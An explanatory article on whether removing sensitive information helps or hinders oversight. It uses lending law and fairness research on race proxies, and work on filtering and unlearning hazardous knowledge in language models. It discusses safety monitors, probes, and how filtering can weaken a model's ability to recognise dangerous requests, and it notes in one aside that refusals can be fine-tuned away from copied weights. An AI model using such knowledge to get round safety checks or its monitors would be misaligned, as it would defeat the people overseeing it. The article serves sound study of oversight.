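# Does removing sensitive knowledge from AI systems help or hinder oversight?

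## What does it mean to remove knowledge from an AI system?

Removing knowledge from an AI system means withholding information from it, or deleting what it has already learned, usually to make the system safer or fairer. Some developers hide an applicant's race from a model that decides on loans, and others delete text about dangerous viruses from a language model's training data. This matters for oversight, the work of detecting, measuring and correcting an AI system's misbehaviour, because the people and tools that do this work often need the same information that the developer removed.

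Suppose a US lender uses a model to decide on car loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes Regulation B, the federal rules on equal credit. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, lenders "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, sex, religion, colour or national origin, with some exceptions. The lender complies, and its model never receives race as an input. A year later, the compliance officer wants to know whether the model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. The loan files contain income, debts and repayment history, but nothing that would let the officer sort the applicants by race.

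*Fair Lending* (2008), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts both sides of the dispute over this rule. The Federal Reserve Board argued that the ban minimised the chance that lenders would use such data to discriminate. Critics replied that it made it harder for researchers and regulators to identify discrimination in loans other than mortgages. A year later, GAO concluded that the missing data limited what regulators could find, but noted that collecting more would cost lenders money, especially small ones.

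Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can face a similar problem with biology. These models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which could help a person make a weapon. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at the AI company Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. OpenAI's documentation for one of its models, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions a filter aimed especially at "hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

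Suppose a user asks a filtered model for help with a single laboratory step, phrased as routine coursework. A model trained on the deleted papers might connect the step with its dangerous use and refuse. The filtered model probably cannot supply the full recipe, as the developer intended, but it may also accept the question as coursework. The developer then doesn't know whether the model can still tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one.

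### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A *weight* is a number that gives the strength of one connection. Developers train the model by showing it many examples and adjusting the weights slightly whenever its output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a model into stages. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next fragment of a text. This requires facts as well as grammar, since a model can more easily continue a passage about influenza if its weights already reflect how the virus spreads. The result is a base model, which has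 broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous ones.

*Post-training* is what developers do to the base model afterwards to suit it to its job. Much of it is *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on additional data. Developers may fine-tune on worked examples of good answers, or reward the model for answers that human raters prefer. A model's refusals come largely from this stage. (Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model too, including someone who wants the refusals gone.)

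The weights hold, roughly, what the model learned during training, and they ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. Each prompt produces new *activations*, the numbers that the network's units compute as the text passes through the layers. These hold, roughly, what the model is computing about that text.

A model's weights contain no entry for influenza that a developer could find and delete. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, notes that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters (its weights and similar learned numbers). That is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful.

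### Four points of removal

Information reaches a model, and the people who check on it, by several routes. A developer can block any of them.

The simplest way is to leave something out of the *inputs to a decision*. A lender does this by dropping the race column, and a tester does it by hiding any sign that a model is being tested. Race is a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic on which a decision should not depend. Withholding it in the hope of preventing discrimination is called fairness through unawareness. One difficulty with this approach is proxies, which are permitted variables, such as postcode, that carry information about the withheld one. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, treats a model's access to race at the moment of prediction as one of many choices about how to use race. Designers may also use race to check whether the training data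 represent the population, or to audit the results after deployment. A lender could withhold race at the moment of prediction and still use it for these other purposes.

Developers can also remove documents from the *training data*, which is called data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter in which a blocklist flags suspect documents and a small trained classifier then checks them. Developers filter biological data too. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of the genome model Evo 2 exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). The protein model ESM3-open was likewise trained without a large set of viral proteins.

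Once a model exists, the developer has to work on the *trained weights*. Changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge is usually called unlearning. Developers often have little choice about the timing, because a privacy claim or copyright suit may arrive long after pretraining, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Finally, knowledge can be removed from the *view of the monitor or auditor*, which lies outside the acting model (the system under oversight). A *monitor* is a person or program that inspects the acting model's inputs, outputs or internal states for misbehaviour. An *auditor* measures the system's behaviour over many cases rather than checking each one as it happens. The compliance officer with no race data is an auditor who lacks information the job requires. A program that reads a chatbot's answers but never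 the users' questions is a monitor with a narrow view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several other places a monitor can look, including the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Blocking access to one of these leaves the acting model unchanged but gives the monitor less information.

Blocking one source of information leaves an AI system's other sources available. A language model that was not trained on a virology paper can still read it if a user pastes it into the prompt or the surrounding software fetches it from the web.

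### Who cannot see the information

In the lender's case, the ban is meant to keep the information from whoever makes the decision. But because nobody asks the question, there is no record, so neither the decision model nor the auditor has the information.

For some kinds of credit, US rules already separate the data used for monitoring from the data used for lending decisions. For loans secured on the applicant's home, CFPB rules require creditors to request information for monitoring purposes, and a related regulation generally requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Any creditor may also ask about race or sex as part of a self-test, but it must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it is monitoring its own compliance, and that the law forbids discriminating based on their answers. In both cases, the creditor can make the information available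 to an auditor without giving it to the decision model.

Opportunities for this are shrinking in some places. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that in May 2026 the bureau reduced the data lenders must collect on small-business loans, dropping prices and the reasons for denials. In April it had removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination because of its results. Lenders therefore have less legal reason under that regulation to look for racial gaps, whatever data they hold.

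With language models, the acting and monitoring roles can overlap. Developers often use one model to write answers and a separate safety classifier to screen them. The classifier is a model trained to label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. If only the acting model learned from filtered text, the classifier keeps whatever knowledge of pathogens it has, but if both were built from the same filtered base model, the deletion affects both. A chatbot that has to decide for itself whether to refuse a request also does some of the monitor's work.

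### Absent or only suppressed

A model may fail to answer a question about a virus because nothing in its weights would let it answer, or because post-training taught it to decline. The two cases can look identical from the outside. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the work behind *Deep Ignorance* aimed to deny the model the knowledge entirely, whereas other methods suppress it afterwards.

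Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Let D be the training data and F the part of it that the model should forget. Now imagine training a fresh model on D without F. Unlearning, in their strict sense, succeeds only if the altered model is close to this retrained one:

distance(altered model, retrained model) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. (Training involves chance, so the comparison is strictly between the distributions of models that each procedure could yield.) The distance may concern the weights or the behaviour. Either way the yardstick is a model that never saw F.

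A model that always refuses to answer can seem to have forgotten perfectly and still fail this test, because the retrained model might use its general knowledge to give a partly correct answer. Yoon and colleagues also imagine a developer who trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove their influence. If the altered model merely stops answering those particular problems, it may keep the general skill it gained from them.

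This standard is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge, meaning facts or procedures that could help someone cause serious harm, because F is not defined in advance. Someone has to decide whether "bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues regard that as a question of policy, and prefer to call most such work suppression, editing or alignment. But people still use "unlearning" in the wider sense, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether the knowledge has been removed.

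One way to look past a model's answers is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to test whether they encode a concept. A researcher feeds the model many texts, some about dangerous pathogens and some not, and records the activations at one layer for each. The researcher then fits a classifier that predicts the label from those numbers. In the common linear form the prediction is

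ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a probability for each label. If the probe does well on texts that played no part in fitting it, the activations carry information about the topic, even when the model's answers give no hint of it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe's high accuracy shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, since the information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have picked up something that tends to accompany the concept, such as how common certain words are, rather than the concept itself. As a check, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. To test whether the model uses the information, they can erase the probe's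 direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does not change, the model may still hold the same information in a second form.

Low probe accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because the model may still contain the knowledge in a form that a simple probe cannot detect. So although a probe can reveal knowledge that a model suppresses, it cannot prove that the knowledge is gone.

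### Producing and recognising

Recognising that a question is about growing a pathogen is a different ability from writing a working protocol for growing one. A bank teller can spot a forged note without being able to print one. Developers who remove hazardous knowledge mostly want to take away a model's ability to produce dangerous content, but a monitor needs to be able to recognise it.

A developer may not be able to remove a model's ability to generate risky material while keeping its ability to understand that material. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) argues that filtering leaves models with little or no exposure to risky material, which impairs their ability to understand and reason about it. The paper also criticises the main alternative, penalising a model for undesirable text, because such methods target what the model generates and do not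 explicitly check or improve what it understands.

Two numbers measure how well a monitor recognizes harmful cases. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A monitor that flags 90 of them has a recall of 90%. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless requests, its false positive rate is 2%. Even at that low rate, more than two thirds of its 288 alarms are false, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Neither number means much without the other, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

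The same trade-off arises when a developer filters training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring each document by two methods and keeping the higher score, to catch as much unsafe text as possible. Because a high score from either method is enough to flag a document, the filter will also tend to flag more harmless material, such as history or science. To limit the loss, the developers also rephrased harmful passages so that they explain the harm.

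To calculate either number, someone must already know which cases are truly harmful. *Safety Pretraining* held back part of its annotations as an answer key. A lender's compliance officer also needs an answer key to compare how often the model wrongly refuses creditworthy people in each racial group, and that key has to include the applicants' race.

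## Does hiding race or sex from a decision model stop it discriminating?

Computer scientists have long doubted "fairness through unawareness", the idea that hiding race or sex from a model makes its decisions fair. A model that never receives an applicant's race cannot use it directly. It can still treat racial groups differently, because other details in the application usually correlate with race and the model tends to learn those correlations during training.

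*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use sensitive attributes such as race. Under this definition, any rule that makes predictions only from the other data about a person counts as fair, because the definition restricts the inputs to a decision and not its results.

*Fairness Through Awareness*, an earlier paper by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), had already explained how to get around hiding race or sex from a model. It called the approach "fairness through blindness" and discussed it in an appendix headed "Catalog of Evils". A decision-maker who may not test for membership of a group can use another test that gives nearly the same answer. For example, deleting the sex and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had found that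 this could be predicted from his male friends' sexual preferences. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, is a much older example of the same method.

Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should receive similar decisions:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is how much two people differ in ways relevant to the decision, and D is how much their chances of each outcome differ under the decision rule M. Someone has to supply d, and comparing people from different groups may require knowledge about those groups, which is the "awareness" in the title.

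Hiding features from a model still appeals to people outside the field. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), lay participants wrote their own fairness criteria. Twelve of them wrote 18 criteria about the decision procedure, and 10 of those required developers to leave certain features out of training. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone.

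### How a model rebuilds a missing attribute

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a variable's capacity to act as a proxy from a model's use of that capacity. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is about capacity, meaning how accurately a permitted variable recovers the withheld one, while "the credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about use. Several variables that look harmless individually may have considerable capacity together. Capacity also varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that correlates strongly with the sensitive attribute in Atlanta but not at all in Georgia as a whole. An auditor looking for proxies will therefore find many variables with some capacity, and needs to know which of them affect decisions.

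A model can learn to use a proxy for race or sex without anyone intending it, because training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on past examples. If past loan officers favoured one group, group membership helps to predict their decisions. Once the developer deletes group membership from the data, any variable that correlates with it becomes more useful for predicting those decisions.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 equally creditworthy applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Postcode 1 has 400 A applicants and 100 B applicants, and postcode 2 has the reverse. Past loan officers approved 80% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants in each postcode, so they ignored postcode.

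A blind model's only input is the postcode. In postcode 1, the officers approved 320 A applicants and 40 B applicants, or 360 out of 500, so the model learns an approval rate of 72%. In postcode 2, they approved 80 A applicants and 160 B applicants, or 240 out of 500, so it learns a rate of 48%. Who gets approved then depends on how the lender turns those scores into decisions.

| Who decides, and how | A approved | B approved | Gap in points |
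|---|---|---|---|
| Past officers | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Blind model, approving at the learned rates | 67.2% | 52.8% | 14.4 |
| Blind model, approving everyone scored above 60% | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Model that sees the group, approving everyone scored above 60% | 100% | 0% | 100 |

If the lender approves people at random at the learned rates, group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 48% = 67.2%, and blinding has removed most of the old gap. If the lender instead approves everyone who scores above 60%, all of postcode 1 gets a loan and nobody in postcode 2 does. The gap is then wider than the one the human officers left behind, although the model still knows nothing about groups. (With a cut-off of 75% the blind model would reject everybody, and the gap would be zero.)

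As the last row shows, a model that could see the group would have done worse than the blind one under the same 60% rule. So the example supports hiding the attribute over simply giving it to the model, but it also shows that a blind model can discriminate more than the people it replaced.

A compliance officer with no record of group membership sees only 72% and 48%, and cannot fill in the gap column without estimating it from other data.

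### Facebook's blind advertising tool

A legal settlement allowed researchers to test this on a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over housing advertisements in 2018. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and employment advertisements. The new version did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests or zip code. Facebook kept the old version for other advertising, so anyone could run the same list through both.

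In *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared Facebook's ordinary audience-building tool with its blind one. To test for gender skew, they drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from no men to all men. They ran the same neutral advertisement, for Google's search page, to the audiences each tool built from these lists, and used Facebook's reports to see who saw it. With the all-female list, the audience reached was about 96% women for the ordinary tool and 91% for the blind one. With the all-male list, it was over 99% men for the ordinary tool and over 95% for the blind one. The blind tool reduced the skew slightly but left most of it.

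Facebook does not report the race of an audience, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race. They built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters and checked how much each audience overlapped with much larger reference lists of voters from each group. To measure an overlap, they asked Facebook for the estimated reach of an audience, excluded the reference list, and noted how much the estimate fell.

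| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference list included | Share of white reference list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

For the lists of Black voters, the blind tool's audiences were slightly more skewed than those of the tool that had access to demographic features. These figures cover only people in the voter files, who were a small part of each audience, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the racial results suggestive.

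The researchers also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The blind tool delivered a generic job advertisement to an audience that was 88% men, compared with 54% when the list contained random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its staff were men, so the tool apparently exaggerated the existing imbalance. This test covered only one employer, and the effect might be smaller for others.

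Sapiezynski and colleagues thought Facebook had probably removed what it promised to remove, and did not accuse it of breaking the settlement. Anyone checking the list of inputs would have passed the tool. The researchers found the skew because they had data on gender from Facebook's reports and on race from public records, neither of which the tool used.

### Letting the model see the attribute

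Leaving an attribute out of a model can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also like red cars, but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the colour of the car will overcharge people of that race.

In the simplest version, the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. The insurer wants to know U, which a model can recover by subtracting A from X, but only if it is given both.

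The red car example supports showing the model race, while the example of the two postcodes supports hiding it. In the insurance case, the accident record is accurate, and the model needs race to interpret a misleading clue. In the lending case, the record consists of prejudiced decisions, and a model given each applicant's group can copy the prejudice more exactly. Whether to hide an attribute therefore depends on how it came to be associated with the outcome, which the data alone may not reveal.

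Kusner and colleagues' own standard, counterfactual fairness, asks whether the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from membership changed too:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the chance of decision y for this person as they are, and the right side is the chance if their group were a′ and their background circumstances U stayed the same. Kusner and colleagues applied this standard to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. A model that left out race and sex came closer to the standard than one that used them, but still failed it for race. Both models roughly passed for sex, because sex had little effect on grades or test scores in this data. These results depend on a causal model,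 and Kusner and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind such models are generally untestable.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, make a different argument for including race in the model. They separate predicting an outcome from deciding how to act on the prediction. A college that wants to admit more Black students should still want the most accurate prediction of how each applicant will do, and can then set a different admission threshold for each group. In their words, "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." Using data on college admissions, they show that including race can increase both equity and efficiency.

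The argument is strong if the decision-maker wants to be fair and is free to act on that. In the invented lending example, nobody adjusted the threshold, and the model given group membership produced a gap of 100 points. The argument also depends on whether the college is predicting something worth predicting. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) warns that data may reflect past discrimination, as when a police force uses old arrest records to forecast crime. A more accurate forecast of arrests could just track more closely where the police have been.

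The law may also forbid setting a different threshold for each race. According to *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), US colleges have had to exclude race and ethnicity from the parts of their admissions process that previously considered them since the Supreme Court's decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* in June 2023.

In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018) offer a compromise called train-then-mask. The developer trains the model with the sensitive attribute included. When the model is in use, the developer sets that attribute to the same value for everyone, then shifts all the scores by a constant chosen to maximize accuracy on held-out data.

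In the lending example, a model trained with the group column learns to score group A at 80% and group B at 40%. It gives postcode no weight, because postcode isn't needed as a stand-in for group. If the lender then labels every applicant as A, everyone scores 80% and the gap disappears. Economists have long used the same reasoning to avoid omitted variable bias, in which leaving a variable out of an analysis distorts the apparent effects of the others.

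Ghili and colleagues tested the method on public datasets about income, credit risk and reoffending. With linear classifiers, it led to smaller gaps between groups than simply dropping the attribute, and less use of other features as proxies for it, with a small loss of accuracy.

Their guarantee covers only models in which the other variables rank people in the same order in every group. If long service in a job raised men's scores and lowered women's, no single ranking would suit both. The method also doesn't remove prejudice that operated through a permitted variable. If the officers had marked down everyone in postcode 2, the model would have learned that penalty and kept it after masking. The developer also needs to know the attribute for the training examples, which the US car lender is mostly not allowed to ask for. Where the law allows it, the records that make masking possible would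 also let an auditor measure the gap.

### Blinding people

Employers and orchestras have tried withholding information from human decision-makers, and economists have measured the results.

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on the initial job application. Supporters hoped this would help Black men in particular, since they are more likely to have a record. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant's name suggested he was Black or white and whether he had a felony conviction. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards.

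This probably happened because employers who could no longer see criminal records used race to guess who had one. The lender's situation was the reverse, since here the law hid the criminal record and race served as the proxy. Withholding a relevant fact can lead a decision-maker to rely on a sensitive attribute that is still visible.

In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated a scheme in which France's public employment service removed names and other identifying details from the CVs it sent to some firms. Firms chose whether to take part, and the service randomly assigned those that did to receive anonymous or ordinary CVs. With ordinary CVs, candidates from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods had about a 1 in 10 chance of an interview, against 1 in 8 for other candidates. With anonymous CVs, their chance fell to about 1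 in 22, while other candidates' chance rose to 1 in 6.

The economists suggest two reasons. Firms willing to volunteer were probably already treating minority candidates relatively well. Recruiters may also have been making allowances that anonymity prevented, such as judging a gap in employment less harshly when they knew the candidate came from a poor area. Firms that refused to take part might have behaved quite differently under a compulsory scheme.

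The most famous evidence for blinding comes from orchestras, many of which began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from major US orchestras and compared how the same musicians fared with and without a screen. They concluded that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and increased her chance of winning the final round severalfold.

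In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman, among others, pointed out that these figures are fragile. In the raw averages, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse had argued in the original paper that screens encouraged a wider range of women to audition, so they followed individual musicians instead. But relatively few musicians played under both conditions, so the estimates have large margins of error, and for the semi-final rounds they suggest that screens hurt women's chances. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged both problems, though the people who later quoted the 50% rarely did. The study is weak evidence that screens helped women, but it doesn't show that screens made no difference or hurt them.

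Auditions are unusually well suited to blinding because the panel hears the playing it has to judge and learns little else about the player. Some orchestras laid carpet to muffle the sound of women's shoes. Most decision models work from files such as CVs and loan applications, which are full of indirect evidence of race and sex. Language models also process names and dialect, and their input has no race column to delete.

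### The case for leaving the attribute out

Blinding reliably prevents one kind of discrimination, in which a model applies different rules to people because of their recorded race or sex. Blinding is also easy to check. An inspector who can see the model's list of inputs can simply read it. If the system is closed, the inspector can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the sensitive attribute and see whether the answers differ. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) treats this test as the best approximation to unawareness for opaque systems. A system can pass when race or sex changes alone but fail when both change at once, so the inspector should test combinations too. Measuring a gap in outcomes between groups takes far more data, and people may still disagree about how large a gap is acceptable.

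The law often favors leaving sensitive features out, as it does for the US car lender. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) says that these features are strictly forbidden in fields such as finance, so unawareness is the only setting consistent with the law there. That is too sweeping, since US mortgage lenders generally have to record race for monitoring, but it fairly describes what many developers believe they are allowed to put into a model.

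More surprisingly, dropping the attribute can narrow gaps at almost no cost. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, start from the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well while treating groups very differently. They pay special attention to logistic regression, a common method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total z into a probability:

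σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the model includes sex, it shifts every woman's total by the same amount. The curve that converts totals into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a shift of 0.75 raises a probability of 90% to 95% but one of 50% to 68%. A penalty that reflects a modest average difference between men and women can therefore decide the outcome for most people near the cut-off.

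Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with New York census data, predicting who earns at least $50,000. A model given education and sex predicted a high income for men with an associate's degree, but for women only if they had a master's degree or higher. It predicted a high income for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. A model given education alone did so for 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women. Without sex, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

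With more realistic sets of variables, on two US census datasets and one of Swiss job seekers, leaving out the sensitive attribute reduced the gap in positive answers by 15% to 80%. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1% and sometimes improved. The gap usually shrank less for race, by around 20%, than for sex.

They also used the Swiss data to imitate a contested Austrian system that would have denied job training to people whose prospects it rated very poor. With gender included, one type of model put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that category. Without gender, it put 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men there, and it ranked people almost as well.

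Other favourable results need more caution. Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, found that leaving race and ethnicity out of models of college grades introduced no notable bias and might even make them fairer. But ACT published the study, and its admissions test supplies some of the scores in those models. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a blind lending model did better than models with explicit fairness corrections, but the applicants were synthetic, and the paper notes that real lending data may contain stronger proxies.

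Hiding the sensitive attribute is enough by itself only under a demanding condition. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model meets their standard if it uses no variable that the attribute affects, directly or through other variables. If each of the two invented postcodes had held 250 applicants from each group, both would have had a past approval rate of 60%, and the blind model could not have distinguished the groups. Real datasets are seldom like that, and Kusner and colleagues expect many to contain few or no variables that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect.

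Höltgen and Oliver do not claim that hiding a sensitive attribute makes a model fair either. They recommend that developers, where they can, build the model both with and without the attribute and compare the results. A lender that has never recorded its applicants' race cannot make that comparison.

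## Can discrimination be found when nobody recorded race or sex?

If a lender never records race, neither its model nor its auditor has that information. The auditor then has to work out from other facts whether one group is getting fewer loans than it should.

In the earlier example of the lender with two postcodes, loan officers approved 360 of the 500 applicants in postcode 1 and 240 of the 500 in postcode 2. If applicants resemble their neighbours, the auditor can work out from population figures that postcode 1 has 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and that postcode 2 has the reverse. But the files don't record which group each applicant belonged to, so the auditor can't see that the officers approved 80% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points.

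Now suppose the lender had used the blind model to approve applicants at random, at a rate of 72% in postcode 1 and 48% in postcode 2. The gap would be only 14.4 points. But the model would also approve about 360 people in postcode 1 and 240 in postcode 2, so an auditor who saw only the totals could not distinguish it from the prejudiced officers.

### How large the gap could be

The auditor can at least rule out some answers. In postcode 1, group A might have received all 360 approvals, or as few as 260 if all 100 B applicants got loans. In postcode 2, anywhere from none to all of the 100 A applicants might have got loans.

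If group A did as badly as possible in both places, the officers approved 260 of its 500 applicants (52%) and 340 of group B's 500 (68%). If group A did as well as possible, they approved 460 of its applicants (92%) and 140 of group B's (28%). Group A's approval rate therefore lies somewhere between 16 percentage points below group B's and 64 points above it, so the auditor can't tell which group the officers favoured.

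Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For each postcode, let p be the share of applicants who belong to group A and q the share whom the lender approved. Then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share who are in A and approved ≤ min(p, q)

In postcode 1, p is 0.8 and q is 0.72, so the share lies between 0.52 and 0.72, or 260 to 360 people. Adding up the extremes across all postcodes gives the smallest and largest possible gaps. No analysis of the same data can narrow this range, because every gap within it fits the data perfectly.

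More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. With ten million loans, the auditor would know the approval rates of 72% and 48% more precisely, but still wouldn't know how many loans went to each group. Each postcode has four unknown numbers (approved and refused applicants in each group), and the known totals give only three independent facts about them. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups cannot be determined exactly without further assumptions if some places contain both groups and the lender approves some applicants there and refuses others.

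That condition has an exception. Suppose the lender uses the blind model that approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2. The auditor then knows that 400 A applicants and 100 B applicants got loans, so the gap is exactly 60 points. An auditor can sometimes measure a blind model's gap exactly in cases where the same method would fail on human officers. But the auditor must know the make-up of every set of applicants that the model treats alike. A census may give that for postcodes, but not for each combination of postcode, income, debts and employment history.

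Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants had stated their race, so the researchers could hide that column, calculate the bounds and then check them against the true gap. They used the applicant's county, income or both as substitutes for race. The bounds always contained the true gap, but they were wide, and the researchers could never rule out a gap of zero when comparing one racial group with the rest.

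Stronger assumptions narrowed the range. If the racial make-up of approved and refused applicants changes only gradually with income, white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or about the same. The size of any gap remained very uncertain.

The method did better in a medical test. The researchers used records of 4,891 patients to examine an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The substitutes for race included genetic variants that are closely related both to race and to the right dose. The bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients. The comparison between white and Black patients was inconclusive.

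Strong proxies for race help an auditor, but they also make it easier for a model that isn't given race to reconstruct it. The mortgage auditor's proxies, county and income, predicted an individual's race too poorly to show whether there was discrimination.

Even a known gap in approval rates doesn't prove discrimination, because groups may differ in their ability to repay. The applicants in the invented example are equally creditworthy, so this problem doesn't arise there. With real applicants, an auditor might prefer to compare approval rates among people who would have repaid. But that information is also missing, because a lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

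### Estimating race from surname and address

A range from −16 to +64 is of little use to a regulator deciding whether to bring a case. To get a single figure, the auditor has to assume something about the missing information.

The auditor could assume that the officers treated A and B applicants alike within each postcode. Group A would then be credited with 80% of the approvals in postcode 1 and 20% of those in postcode 2. The estimated gap would be 14.4 points, the same as the lottery's and about a third of the real one, because the assumption rules out the discrimination the audit was meant to find.

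The auditor could instead assume that the officers approved each group at the same rate in both postcodes. If a and b are those two rates, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.72

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.48

and the solution is a = 80% and b = 40%. This gives the right gap of 40 points, but only because the invented officers ignored postcode. Real lenders take account of income, which varies from place to place. Both assumptions fit the totals perfectly, so the totals can't show which one to believe.

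US auditors usually have surnames as well as addresses. Their best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the two with census data to estimate a person's race. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 3 to 2. If the applicant's neighbourhood is home to four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, BISG multiplies those odds by four. This gives 12 to 2, or about an 86% chance.

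This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. The assumption would fail if, for example, Asian Americans of Chinese and Indian descent tended to live in different neighbourhoods.

The CFPB used BISG in its case against Ally Bank, a large car lender, which settled for $98 million in 2013. The method was controversial, and in 2015 the staff of a US House committee called it "junk science" in the title of a report.

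*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) investigated why such methods seemed to exaggerate racial gaps, and compared two ways of using the probabilities. An auditor can assign a race to everyone whose probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and leave out the rest. Or the auditor can use the probabilities as weights, counting the applicant above as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one.

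The researchers tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, again checking the results against the applicants' own answers. The public records omit surnames, so they estimated race using only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small neighbourhood area. Labelling overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

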